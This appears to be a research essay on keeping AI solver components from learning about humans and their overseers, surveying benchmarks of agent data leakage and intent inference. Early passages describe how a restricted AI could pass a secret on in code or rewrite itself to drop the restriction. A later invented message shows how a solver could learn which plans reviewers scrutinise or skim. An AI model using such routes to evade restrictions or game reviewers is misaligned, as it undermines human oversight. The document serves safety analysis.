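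One version is the secret-keeping AI. Its designers choose a secret and allow only those ways of behaving in which the AI's actions carry no information about it. For any action a, and any two values s and t that the secret could have:

```
p(a | secret = s) = p(a | secret = t)
```

No information leaks when the mutual information between the secret and the AI's actions is zero. The AI picks the behavior that best serves its goal among those that meet this condition.

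If the secret is a password, a secret-keeping AI cannot use it even after watching its owner type it. This restriction is stricter than never giving the AI the password, because an ordinary AI that has read its owner's emails might guess that the password is the name of the owner's dog. A secret-keeping AI can't act on that guess, because its actions would then depend on the password. But it may still have the password stored inside it, so a fault in the restriction could release it, which can't happen with an AI that never received the password and can't guess it.

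For the transit solver, the secret could be the committee's tastes. A secret-keeping solver would produce the same mix of designs whatever those tastes were, even if the planner had attached the minutes by mistake. This would address Kumar and Garrabrant's main concern about audits. But the definition doesn't explain how to train such a solver, and it has at least three weaknesses.

First, the AI must also ignore anything closely tied to the secret. Suppose the secret is the election date, and in every situation the AI considers possible, the committee votes exactly two weeks before the election. The AI then can't act on the date of the vote, and perhaps can't even try to meet the deadline. How much it must ignore depends on which situations its designers told it to consider possible.

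The AI can also pass the secret on in code. Suppose the secret is whether the committee would accept a plan without the Riverside bus, and the AI can see a coin toss. It writes down the true answer if the coin lands heads and the opposite if it lands tails. Its answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no" whatever the truth is, so the AI satisfies the definition. But anyone else who saw the coin can work out the secret. The designers could fix this by requiring that the AI's actions reveal nothing about the secret even to someone who knows everything else the AI saw.

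An AI that can rewrite itself may also remove the restriction. The definition allows this because the decision to remove it need not depend on what the secret is. The rewritten AI wouldn't know the secret at first, but it could learn and use it, much like the further models that Hubinger's STEM AI might create.

### There is only one humanity to test

These definitions suit passwords because a password could easily have been different. Engineers can run a system a thousand times with a new random password each time and check whether its behaviour changes with the password. They can't do the same with facts about humans because, as another comment under Christiano's post points out, nobody can repeat the whole training process in many worlds where humans are different.

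Calculating the mutual information would require a probability for each way people might have been, and the probability of each message in each case. A developer might assign the first set of probabilities without repeated trials, as the observer did in the earlier example by treating the eight institutions as equally likely. But nobody can work out with any confidence what a transport authority would ask for if people didn't sleep at night or had no attachment to their families, and the planner learned to write requests from text by actual humans.

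The problem is less serious for some parts of the bus-line request. Marsh's name, the election date, the committee's powers and the mayor's wishes could all have been different, and a developer can invent alternatives and see whether the request changes. The fact that people leave home in the morning is much harder to vary. A developer could invent passengers who travel at random, but the solver would be working on a problem that no real city has. So these tests are better suited to facts about particular people and institutions than to general human psychology. That is some comfort, because the dangerous facts about oversight are facts about particular people and institutions.

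For general facts about humans, the same comment discusses using an adversary, a second model that tries to answer questions about the forbidden subject by reading the solver's intermediate states. These are the numbers the solver's network computes between its input and its output. The developers train the solver to do its job in a way that makes the adversary fail.

If the forbidden subject is a password that the adversary has never seen, any success above chance must come from the solver's states. But an adversary answering questions about people may have learned the answers in its own training. Suppose it answers 95 out of 100 questions about human habits correctly, with or without access to the solver's states. Those scores could be the same whether the solver had learned nothing about people or a great deal.

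The developers could stop the adversary from learning so much by limiting its training time or computing power. According to the comment, the solver might then learn about people anyway and easily hide this from such a weak adversary. The commenter is mostly put off the approach for other reasons, but would still like to know whether some version of it could work.

An adversary that reads only the planner's messages is easier to set up. It could try to guess the client, as the observer did among the eight institutions. If it guesses correctly more often than chance, the messages leak information, but if it doesn't, a more capable reader still might.

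### Inputs that another universe could have produced

A stricter test for "what humans are like" does not depend on any particular adversary. It comes from a proposal for training an AI on a specific task, and it allows only inputs that would be equally likely in a universe where different minds had built the AI under different laws of physics. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows why this would work:

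```
odds after the input = odds before × p(input | our universe) / p(input | the other universe)
```

If the input is equally likely in both universes, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. This is true for any reader, however intelligent, so the test would still protect against a solver far more capable than its developers expected. Tests that rely on an adversary can't guarantee this. Someone still has to judge what is likely in another universe, but for very abstract inputs this is fairly easy.

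Training a system on ordinary web text fails this test completely. Training it on games of Go that it plays against itself comes close to passing, since the games follow from a few simple rules, but the 19-by-19 board is still a human choice. Simulated objects with random shapes, moving under Newton's laws, would be more useful to an engineer but would also reveal more about our universe.

The AI also needs a sealed computer, with error-correcting memory and no clock, network connection, or outside source of randomness, so that its calculations depend only on the inputs that the developers chose. This takes some care. When several processors share a long sum, the order in which they add the numbers can change the rounding in the last digits, and those digits hint at how the computer works. Sealing the computer also doesn't stop the AI's answers from influencing the people who read them.

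The test is stricter than necessary for a solver that should know physics but not people. Changing the laws of physics in the other universe also keeps facts about chemistry and viruses from the AI. A developer who is happy for the solver to know those facts could change only the minds. The strength of steel would then pass the test, because it doesn't depend on who is asking.

The bus-line request would fail even this milder version of the test because it refers to euros, a school and a Tuesday. Even without any words, its grid of counts would show a human morning rush hour. The vaccine container fails too, because its 12-kilogram limit suits what a person can lift. A planner could pass by sending random numbers, but they would be no use to any passenger. One objection to the test is that it rules out most engineering.

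### Hiding fixed facts from a more capable system

Christiano doubts that hiding information about humans is a good basis for safety. His post concerns an AI trained to answer questions honestly, which might instead learn to predict what a human would say if that is easier. He calls this the instrumental policy. Hiding facts about humans and the training process might make prediction harder, so that the AI learns to answer honestly. Christiano considers two ways it might learn to predict people anyway.

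In one case, the AI already has a model of humans and reuses it to answer questions. An AI with no information about humans couldn't do this. But Christiano thinks some information will inevitably leak in practice, because objects made by humans show how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. The AI could use this knowledge to predict the answers people expect, but might not need it to answer honestly. Training could therefore produce something between honesty and prediction. He says a moderate leak might be fine but would make him quite uncomfortable.

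In the other, the AI uses what it observes to learn to translate its own picture of the world into the one humans have. Hiding information doesn't help, because training on questions and answers already reveals enough about how humans see the world. How far this applies to a solver depends on who or what marks its work. A solver trained on proofs that a computer checks would learn much less about people this way than one trained on designs that engineers have rated.

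Christiano's broader worry is that any approach that avoids human models relies on "security through obscurity", a term from computer security for protecting a system by hiding how it works. A restricted solver stays safe only if a fixed set of facts remains hidden from it, while each new version is better at working things out. A new solver might learn more than its predecessor from the same trip table. Leaking these facts is more serious than leaking a password, because people can't change what they are like the way they can change a password.

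*Truth and Advantage*, a response to a draft essay on AI safety, makes a similar point about an AI trained to avoid the thought that the Earth is round. It argues that the AI will predictably come across "some shadow of that truth" once it is in use, and that training alone could prevent this only by crippling the AI so badly that it could never invent trigonometry or telescopes. It allows an exception if the developers carefully choose where the AI works and also limit its tendency to model the world. A planner that controls everything the solver reads is an attempt at the first condition, and filtered training is an attempt at the second.

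Christiano is more hopeful about making the training process too complex for the AI to reason about easily, by including other machine-learning systems in it. He compares this to hiding a secret key, or to giving the defender more computing power than the attacker. The complexity can grow as the AI improves, while the facts about humans stay the same.

For now, he strongly prefers methods that would work even if the AI understood both humans and its own training well. He concedes that hiding information avoids the difficulties he raised in two earlier posts, and he could imagine returning to it if other approaches failed, but he wrote in 2021 that he was "not nearly that desperate yet."

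## How much personal and institutional information do components pass on?

Christiano expected some information about people to leak in practice. Nobody has measured how much would reach a solver, but privacy researchers have measured leaks in ordinary systems of AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools. In their benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, an agent reads private facts while doing a job that needs only a few of them, and the researchers count how often it passes on the rest.

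### A coordinator and a worker

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) is the benchmark closest to a planner and a solver. It has 1,000 scenarios, 250 each in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario has a task, such as scheduling a patient's follow-up appointment, and a "vault" of private fields, such as diagnoses, account numbers and salaries. The typical vault holds 29 fields, of which the task needs three. Two experts in the domain rated every field, and a field counted as necessary only if both thought the task definitely or probably required it.

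Five models attempted each scenario twice, once with a single agent doing all the work and once with a coordinator handing work to a second agent, the worker. After discarding 21 runs that timed out or were incomplete, the researchers had 4,979 traces, each recording both attempts.

The researchers identified seven channels through which private data can travel: final outputs, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool results, shared memory, system logs and saved files. They measured final outputs, messages between agents and shared memory in all 4,979 traces, but measured tool inputs and system logs only in a sample of 100 scenarios per model. They only demonstrated the method on tool results and saved files.

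A channel leaks if it contains a vault field that is not on the list of necessary fields. To find leaks, the researchers searched for unique marker strings they had planted in the vaults, then for recognisable formats such as social security numbers. Finally, a language model judged whether the text expressed a private field in other words. This last step found about four-fifths of the leaks, because agents mostly paraphrase, writing for example that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" instead of copying the diagnostic code. On 1,000 labelled test passages, the three steps together caught 93 per cent of leaks and wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of clean passages.

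Messages between agents leaked in 68.8 per cent of traces and shared memory in 46.7 per cent. The final outputs of the two-agent system leaked in 27.2 per cent, compared with 43.2 per cent for a single agent. In 41.7 per cent of traces the final output was clean but an internal channel was not, so anyone who checked only the output would have missed the leak. Messages leaked more than outputs in all five models:

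| Model | Leaks in final outputs | Leaks in messages between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% |

Splitting a task among agents raises total exposure because the coordinator has to send instructions to the workers, and coordinators tend to forward the whole context of the task, including private fields. In one healthcare workflow that the researchers audited, a scheduling agent returned a harmless appointment confirmation, but its message to a second agent contained the patient's complete medical record. A single agent reads the same record but sends no such message, and the researchers did not count reading the record as a leak. *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) also reports that language models leak more personal data to agents than to humans.

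The reason the final outputs were cleaner is less clear. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that dividing a task reduces the pressure on any single output. They also point out that the coordinator got a more structured prompt, which may have made its answers less wordy. They didn't test the single-agent setup with that prompt.

The cleaner final output does not help a solver's developer, because the solver reads the coordinator's messages instead. El Yagoubi and colleagues concede that oversharing between trusted agents is not always a breach of privacy, since outsiders may never see the data. But their strict definition is the right one for a solver meant to know nothing about people.

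The figure of 68.8 per cent needs some caution, because messages leaked in only 28 to 35 per cent of cases in a smaller test of four popular frameworks (software kits for building agents). The paper attributes the lower figure to the absence of attacks, such as planted text that tries to trick an agent into revealing data, but its main results contradict this. Attacks made little difference in the main test, where half of the scenarios included one, and messages leaked in 69.3 per cent of the traces without an attack. The tasks or settings probably differed in some other way, so a range of about 30 to 70 per cent seems fairer than either number.

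The results for tool inputs were no better. In the sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents sent unneeded private data to outside tools in 62 per cent (GPT-4o-mini) to 86 per cent (Llama 3.3 70B) of cases, though their final outputs contained almost no such data.

### What redaction cost

El Yagoubi and colleagues also tested several defences. In one set of scenarios, a filter on final outputs cut leaks in those outputs from 48 to 1 per cent but left leaks in internal channels at 31 per cent, because it did not check those channels. An instruction to protect privacy reduced leaks in final outputs to 19 per cent, but internal leaks only to 29 per cent.

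The researchers then built an interceptor that masked unneeded fields in messages and shared memory, and tried it on 120 scenarios. Internal leaks fell from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent. The agents completed 73.9 per cent of tasks, down from 78.6 per cent, a loss of 4.7 percentage points with a margin of error from 1.2 to 8.2. Most of the loss came in scenarios where the agents legitimately needed to share data, so the interceptor seems to have removed some fields that the worker needed. In 50 other scenarios, the researchers barred the agents from sharing any sensitive data, and task success dropped to between 35 and 65 per cent.

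Much of the work in these scenarios concerns a particular person, such as a patient or a borrower. A solver that designs containers or bus lines might lose less from redaction, but the experiment doesn't test that.

### Newer models still leak

All five of AgentLeak's models date from 2024. *AgentCIScope* (2026) covers much newer ones on 936 tasks, and reports both how often an agent leaked in its first run and how often it leaked when the tasks were run repeatedly:

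| Model | Framework | Tasks completed | Leaks, first run | Leaks, repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |

These rates come from different tasks, so they can't show whether models have improved since AgentLeak. Even agents that complete nearly every task still leak information in a third to a half of them. Leak rates depend on the framework as well as the model. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) found rates from 0.3 to 43 per cent across eight frameworks given the same material, with the most leaks in tool inputs and outputs.

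The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea ran a smaller test with more detailed scoring. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three unnamed models 12 routine jobs, such as welcoming a new employee or processing a refund. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every job ten times per model. Between 15.0 and 58.3 per cent of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the institute and the set of jobs.

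One job was to answer a pushy customer's questions about a late laptop without revealing who supplied it or at what price. In every one of Singapore's runs of this job, two of the models met all the criteria for correctness but broke at least one rule about handling data. The third model broke no such rule in any of the 60 runs Singapore made with its own six jobs. A model can therefore do the work without leaking data, although this one completed only 58.3 per cent of those runs without some other mistake.

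### Conversations between agents that remember

An agent with a lasting memory can bring facts from old jobs into new ones. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) gave agents the stored memories of ten invented people, with an average of 147 facts about each person's health, money, relationships and other matters. One agent, the sender, then contacted another for a purpose such as negotiating with a landlord. Pairing each person with the nine others in 49 situations gave 4,410 conversations. GPT-5 labelled which facts were appropriate to share in each situation, and a smaller model detected which ones the sender had revealed.

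The researchers measured the share of inappropriate facts that the models revealed. Their percentages are far lower than AgentLeak's because AgentLeak counts any trace with at least one leak. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model that reasons before it answers, revealed about 1.6 per cent of the inappropriate facts in one-turn conversations and 4.9 per cent in six-turn conversations. But Qwen3-8B-Thinking leaked about as much in one turn as in six, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed below 1 per cent at both lengths.

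Senders that shared more of what the task required also leaked more. Qwen3-4B-Instruct revealed 39.8 per cent of the necessary facts and 3.6 per cent of the inappropriate ones, while Llama 3.1 8B revealed 25.7 and 0.9 per cent. Sharma and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more. Another possible explanation is that some models simply say more than others, since the largest Qwen model tested leaked less than the two smallest. An instruction to complete the task at all costs raised leakage by 39 per cent on average. All the models were fairly small and had freely downloadable weights, so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

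The choice of receiver made almost no difference, with average leakage between 2.3 and 2.6 per cent for all five. In a pipeline, the planner is usually the sender. If the same pattern holds there, leakage will depend mostly on what the planner tends to include in its messages, and restricting the solver will not change that.

### Conclusions that no single message contains

A planner can also reveal information that appears in none of its sources. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that prepares a weekly expense report for its user's manager. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, and the calendar shows lunch with a man called Jason. The contact list says that Jason recruits for a competitor, and the user's search history includes "non-compete validity". The assistant combines these and tells the manager that the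 user may be looking for another job.

Their benchmark, TOP-Bench, has 1,000 cases of this kind. In each case, a model chooses from six tools, reads what they return and answers a harmless request. Two to five of the results each contain information needed for the request and a fragment of a sensitive conclusion. The fragments support the conclusion only when combined, and the model can complete the request without stating it.

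Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 98.0 per cent of the requests on average and revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6 per cent. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7 per cent when the conclusion depended on two results to 93.4 per cent when it depended on five. For the four models that could reason before answering, doing so lowered the average from 89.4 to 81.4 per cent. In a further 11 per cent of cases, the conclusion appeared in the model's written reasoning but not in its answer. Combining reasoning with the most effective of three privacy instructions lowered the average to 69.8 per cent.

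Qiao and colleagues built every case so that the request needed all the revealing results. The 88.6 per cent figure therefore describes what models do when they have those results. The researchers say it is not an estimate of how often this happens in real use.

This finding is a problem for any filter that checks one message at a time, because each tool result would pass. The planner may combine the results and write its conclusion into its request to the solver, or the solver may combine them if it calls the tools itself. Combining a series of requests could perhaps reveal the goal behind them in the same way.

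### Free text, menus and clicks

Two benchmarks of agents that use websites show which parts of a tool call leak most. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) has 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, a shop and a site for software projects. The agent reads a chat or an email thread that contains both the details it needs and private facts it doesn't need. In one example, the agent should approve a colleague's code with a short comment, but it also mentions another colleague's upcoming absence.

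The agents, built on models from 2024, leaked information in 9.8 per cent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 45.9 per cent (GPT-4o-mini) of tasks. A privacy instruction with worked examples reduced the range to between 6.1 and 17.9 per cent, but lowered task success by 1.6 to 5.7 percentage points. A model's answers to questions about privacy are a poor guide to its behaviour. When asked directly, GPT-4o-mini gave the answer that protects privacy 89 per cent of the time, but it protected privacy in only 54 per cent of tasks. The Llama models protected privacy slightly more often in tasks than in their answers.

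Most leaks came from tasks that call for long passages of text. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) notes that oversharing often concentrates in support tickets, notifications, shared notes and handoffs between teams. A planner's request to a solver is also a handoff, and it usually has a text field.

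Choosing from a menu can also reveal a private fact. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping agents on the live Amazon and eBay sites, with 180 tasks and 1,080 runs. Suppose a user asks for glucose test strips and mentions a divorce. The agent overshares if it types "for recently divorced women" into the search bar or clicks on a product labelled "Divorce Party". With GPT-4o on Amazon, one framework produced 905 instances of oversharing through clicks and similar actions and 182 through typed text. On eBay, the same framework produced only 28 through actions and 58 through text, so the pattern depends on how many revealing things there are to click. The paper also defines oversharing broadly, counting any detail irrelevant to the purchase, including a preference for Bluetooth.

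Roh and colleagues then removed the irrelevant details before the agent saw the request, and task success rose in most conditions, by up to 17.9 percentage points. AgentLeak's interceptor lowered task success, perhaps because it masked fields that two agents were sharing in the middle of a job, whereas Roh and colleagues removed details the task didn't need, such as the divorce of a shopper looking for test strips. In a small trial with 13 invented users, telling the agent to ignore irrelevant information instead of removing it raised oversharing from 58.9 to 86.0 per cent.

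### A message can pass every privacy test and still teach strategy

All these benchmarks start from a list of facts, categories or conclusions that an agent should keep to itself, and their lists consist mostly of what privacy law protects, such as diagnoses, account numbers and home addresses. Here is an invented message that contains none of these:

```
Keep the cost below 10 million euros a year. Anything above that goes
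to the full council.

Put the travel times in an appendix. Reviewers read the summary and the
cost table.

The last two plans with a transfer at Market Square were rejected.
```

Nothing in this message would trigger a privacy filter. But a solver could gain strategic knowledge from it by learning which plans get a stricter review, which pages the reviewers skip and what they tend to reject.

A longer list would not fully solve the problem, because several of these benchmarks also rest on a theory of privacy that has a different purpose. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that sharing information is wrong when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. A patient expects a doctor to pass a diagnosis to a specialist but not to a bank. By this standard, telling a bus planner how the council reviews bus plans is proper, so the planner's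 message leaks nothing in Nissenbaum's sense, however much it reveals to the solver about oversight.

The lists of necessary facts cause a similar problem, because a benchmark never counts a fact that the task requires, whatever else the fact reveals. The trip table in the bus-line request would be on such a list, so the benchmark would not count anything the table shows about where people live and work.

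Some of the tests include facts about institutions. In one of Baek and colleagues' scenarios, an assistant must send a meeting summary to both companies that attended, using notes that mention one is considering suing the other. AgentLeak's corporate vaults include merger plans and other business strategy. Around 54 per cent of corporate traces leaked through at least one of the three main channels, compared with 87 per cent in healthcare. This doesn't show that agents protect strategy better than diagnoses, because the corporate vaults also hold salaries and performance reviews, and El Yagoubi and colleagues recorded only whether a channel leaked, not which fields were exposed.

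General knowledge of how people behave is even harder to test this way. If researchers plant a diagnosis they invented and it turns up in a message, the agent must have passed it on. They can't do the same with the fact that tired reviewers skim long reports, because an ordinary model already has it from training. A planner could also convey that fact to a solver without stating it, by always asking for a short summary and a long appendix.

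## Can a component work out the goal behind its requests?

Privacy benchmarks count the facts that an agent passes on, but a reader can also infer things that no message states. Suppose a solver receives successive requests for a cold container, a delivery route between villages without electricity, and the number of small glass vials that fit in a backpack. It could guess that somebody is planning a vaccination campaign. Researchers have tested this kind of inference on ordinary AI agents, using an observer that sees an agent's tool calls but not the request that prompted them.

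### From tool calls back to the user's request

In *IntentMiner*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider a person who asks a trusted agent a question. The agent then calls tools that outside companies run. The companies carry out the calls honestly, but one also studies its logs to work out what the person wanted. That company sees only the description of each tool, the arguments the agent sent and the results the tool returned, never the person's question. A solver that a planner calls as a tool is in much the same position.

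The IntentMiner procedure has a language model analyse each call in three steps. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to know which languages people commonly speak in Brazil, and the agent calls a tool named "Get Languages for Country" with the argument "BR".

1. The model reads the tool's name and description, which show that somebody wants to know the languages of some country.
2. It reads the arguments. "BR" probably means Brazil, but a two-letter code can be ambiguous.
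3. It reads the result, "Portuguese", which fits Brazil and so supports the guess.

If the agent made several calls, the model analyses them one at a time and combines its conclusions into a single statement of what the user wanted. Removing any one of the three steps and the information it uses lowered agreement with the user's real request by 14 to 22 per cent. Without the second step, the model concluded only that the user was asking about "a specific country" and wanted to check whether people there spoke Portuguese.

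The test data came from ToolACE, a collection of 11,300 dialogues between simulated users, agents and tools, of which 1,043 involve tool calls. Six language models each served as the observer, and three others judged whether each inferred intent matched the original request. Agreement ranged from 0.73 for Qwen3 to 0.86 for Gemini 2.5, the only model to reach the paper's headline figure of over 85 per cent. Claude 3.5 scored 0.77, and GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 0.83 and 0.84.

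These scores measure how well the observer recovered the request, which is sometimes easy. In another example, a user asks for a diet suited to high blood pressure, borderline high cholesterol and prediabetes. The agent copies all three conditions into the arguments of a tool called "Heart_Healthy_Food_Recommender", so the observer has little left to infer. A solver has to know its task to carry it out, but its developers want to hide the purpose behind that task.

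One of the paper's cases comes closer to this. A user considering investing in a bank asks an agent to examine its finances. The agent requests a quarterly report, two financial ratios and a credit-risk rating, and none of these calls mentions investing. IntentMiner inferred that the user was examining the bank for "potential investment or lending decisions", which is nearly right. But Yao and colleagues did not score such cases separately, so the agreement figures don't show how often an observer can recover a purpose missing from the calls.

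An observer may not need to read the calls. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that run on a user's own computer and visit 70 to 140 web domains to answer one question. The observer, which could be an internet provider, sees which domains the agent visits and when, but not the search terms or the pages. It recovered over 73 per cent of what the paper calls the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts. After watching several sessions, it also inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits, such as gender and political ideology. The attack still worked when 40 per cent of the traffic was hidden.

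The same could happen in a pipeline, because a planner that removed all prose from its requests would still reveal which calculations it wanted and in what order. However, Jeong and colleagues' observer learned from prompts paired with the traffic each prompt produced. A solver would have such examples only if its developers trained it on logs that included the users' original requests.

### The mosaic effect

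The planner's requests may reveal more together than any of them alone. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,001 research tasks. In each task, an agent answers a chain of questions, and most chains draw on both a company's private documents and public web pages. Each answer becomes part of a later question, so the agent often needs a private fact to know what to search for on the web. Another language model, acting as an adversary, sees only the agent's web queries, in order.

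The paper's main example is about a fictional company, Lee's Market. The agent must find out how much the company's online traffic grew in 2020. It searches the web for this twice, although the answer, 15 per cent, is in a private document. The next question depends on that number, and might be "In which year was Instagram's content share 15 per cent?" The agent's third query therefore contains the figure but has no obvious connection with Lee's Market. An adversary that reads all three queries can guess that the third uses the answer to the first two, and conclude that the company's traffic grew by 15 per cent.

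This is the mosaic effect, in which pieces of information that look harmless separately reveal more when combined. The idea predates AI agents, and legal scholars have discussed it in connection with national security and freedom of information. In TOP-Bench, the agent combined the pieces and stated the conclusion, whereas in MosaicLeaks the reader combines them, so a filter on the planner's messages would find no conclusion to remove.

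Gurung and colleagues measured three levels of inference:

- **Intent leakage:** the adversary correctly guesses the questions the agent is researching.
- **Answer leakage:** the adversary receives questions about the private documents and answers at least one correctly.
- **Full-information leakage:** the adversary states at least one true private fact without being asked about it.

They also report a broader rate, privacy leakage, which counts every run in which the adversary got a private fact at least partly right, with or without a question to guide it. It excludes intent. The table shows the results for six models on 344 test tasks, averaged over three runs.

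| Model | Tasks solved | Intent | Answers | Unprompted facts | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B-IT | 63.6% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 2.3% | 9.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.4% | 42.2% | 21.8% | 14.6% | 42.9% |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 51.4% | 53.8% | 17.5% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48.7% | 51.1% | 18.7% | 11.7% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.4% | 45.8% | 15.4% | 10.4% | 33.4% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 15.2% | 25.3% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 19.1% |

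The model that solved the most tasks also leaked the least private information, so an agent doesn't have to leak to be useful. Chroma Context-1 leaked little too, perhaps because it found so few private answers that it rarely had one to put into a query.

For every model, the adversary guessed the research questions about two to four times as often as it answered a private question exactly. This is unsurprising, because both a search query and a planner's request to a solver have to describe the information needed.

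The true rate of intent leakage may be higher still. StepFun-3.5-Flash acted as both adversary and judge in these tests, and the researchers repeated part of them with Claude Opus 4.7 in both roles. On the same 100 sets of queries from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, StepFun found intent leakage in 51.3 per cent and Opus in 96.3 per cent. Opus may guess the questions better or mark the guesses more leniently, and the experiment can't show which because it changed both roles at once. The two models agreed much more closely on which private questions the adversary had answered.

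### Training an agent to search more discreetly

Gurung and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, at first rewarding it only for good research, such as finding and choosing the right document. The share of tasks it solved rose from 48.7 to 59.3 per cent, but its privacy leakage also rose, from 34.0 to 51.8 per cent. It sent 7.4 web queries per task, up from 3.8, which gave the adversary more queries to analyse.

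Their other method, Privacy-Aware Deep Research, adds a penalty for leaks. A classifier estimates the probability, P, that a set of queries reveals private information. Each time the agent sends a new batch of queries, the method calculates two costs:

```
direct cost = max(0, P(new batch) − 0.5)

mosaic cost = max(0, P(recent batches + new batch)
                     − max(P(recent batches), 0.5))

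penalty = the larger of the two costs
```

Suppose the first two queries about Lee's Market have a 40 per cent chance of revealing something private, the third has a 20 per cent chance on its own, and all three together have a 90 per cent chance. The third query's direct cost is zero, but its mosaic cost is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4. The agent receives this penalty because of what the third query reveals when combined with the first two, even though it looked harmless on its own.

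With this training, privacy leakage fell to 6.5 per cent, while the share of tasks solved rose to 58.1 per cent. Two variants, one that used only the direct penalty and one that penalised only leaks from combining batches, left leakage at about 15 per cent. The trained agent sent more queries than the original, 5.1 per task, but the share that named the company fell from 42.9 to 16.8 per cent. In one task, the original model searched for "MediConn Solutions cloud migration announcement Q1 2025 infrastructure percentage". The trained model searched for "healthcare technology cloud migration trends 2024-2025" and still solved the task.

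The developer of a pipeline could try to train a planner in the same way, using the solver's messages in place of the web queries. But the method was less successful at hiding intent. StepFun still guessed the trained agent's research questions in 24.2 per cent of runs, and on the smaller sample Opus did so in 75.7 per cent. One likely reason is that the classifier had learned to detect private facts, so the agent was not penalised for revealing what it was researching. Penalising it for revealing intent might work better. There is probably a limit, though, because a request too vague to reveal its subject may also be too vague to answer.

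### What people reveal by arranging things

Besides an agent's messages and searches, the observer could also learn about people from the data it works on, because people arrange the world to suit themselves. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses this to infer preferences from a single snapshot. The method was meant to help robots. Someone who gives a robot a task usually forgets to list the things it shouldn't damage along the way, and the robot can infer some of them from the state of the room.

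In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and doesn't mention the vase in its path. The vase is intact, although Alice has been walking around the room for some time. Suppose, for illustration, that she has walked past it 20 times, and that someone who didn't care about it would knock it over one time in ten. The vase would then survive 20 careless trips only 12 per cent of the time, but would almost always survive if she took care. Finding it intact therefore multiplies the odds that she cares by about eight.

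The method applies this reasoning to every past that could have led to the present state:

```
p(state | preferences) = sum over all pasts that end in this state
                         of  p(past | preferences)
```

The robot picks the preferences that make the present state most likely. It assumes that Alice usually chooses actions that serve her preferences but sometimes makes mistakes.

Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated grid worlds. The robot avoided the vase without being told to. In another test, the robot had no task but saw two apples in a basket that had started out empty. It inferred that Alice wanted apples picked and picked more. The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. Its survival was then no evidence of her wishes, and the robot broke it. The method also can't recognise preferences that people have done nothing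 to satisfy, such as the wish for oxygen in the air.

These tests gave the robot a lot of help. It knew exactly how its world worked, and the researchers had listed the features that might matter, such as broken vases and apples in baskets. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, removed the need for that list and applied the idea to simulated robots with moving joints. Their program could sometimes reproduce a skill from one snapshot of it. They point out that a snapshot can also mislead, since a messy room may only mean that its owner is too busy to clean it.

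A solver could reason this way about a bus network. Suppose the transport authority's planner attaches the current timetable to its trip table. The solver can calculate the cheapest network that would carry those passengers and compare it with the existing one. If a line runs every five minutes through a district with few passengers, somebody has probably been willing to pay for it. The solver can't tell whether that person was a mayor or a hospital director, or whether the line is left over from busier times. But the two tables have given it some evidence of what people in the city may value.

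What people avoid can be informative too. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that can reach its goal over a paved path or a carpet. If the carpet shows no footprints, people have probably been avoiding it. In the same way, a solver might look for a reason why no bus uses a wide, direct street.

The planner's constraints, such as the weight limit that rules out thicker insulation for the vaccine container, also result from choices. Whenever a request rules out the best technical answer, the solver can infer that something else matters to whoever sent it. This may be the hardest kind of leakage to prevent, because the solver needs the constraints to do its job and can use its technical knowledge to spot the unusual ones.

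### How far this carries over to a restricted solver

The percentages from IntentMiner and MosaicLeaks are weak evidence of how much a restricted solver would infer, because every observer in both studies was a general language model with prior knowledge of what investors look for in a bank. The users in ToolACE were simulated, and the private documents in MosaicLeaks came from three invented companies.

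Gurung and colleagues also designed their tasks to encourage agents to leak. When they generated a question to be answered from the web, they told the model writing it that the previous answer was a private company value, to prompt questions that would put this value into a search. A model then wrote two or three sample queries for each question, and they rejected the question if none of the queries contained the linking detail. They describe the result as a stress test. The adversaries also had no task except guessing, whereas a solver has a technical problem to work on and may have no reason to ask who sent it.

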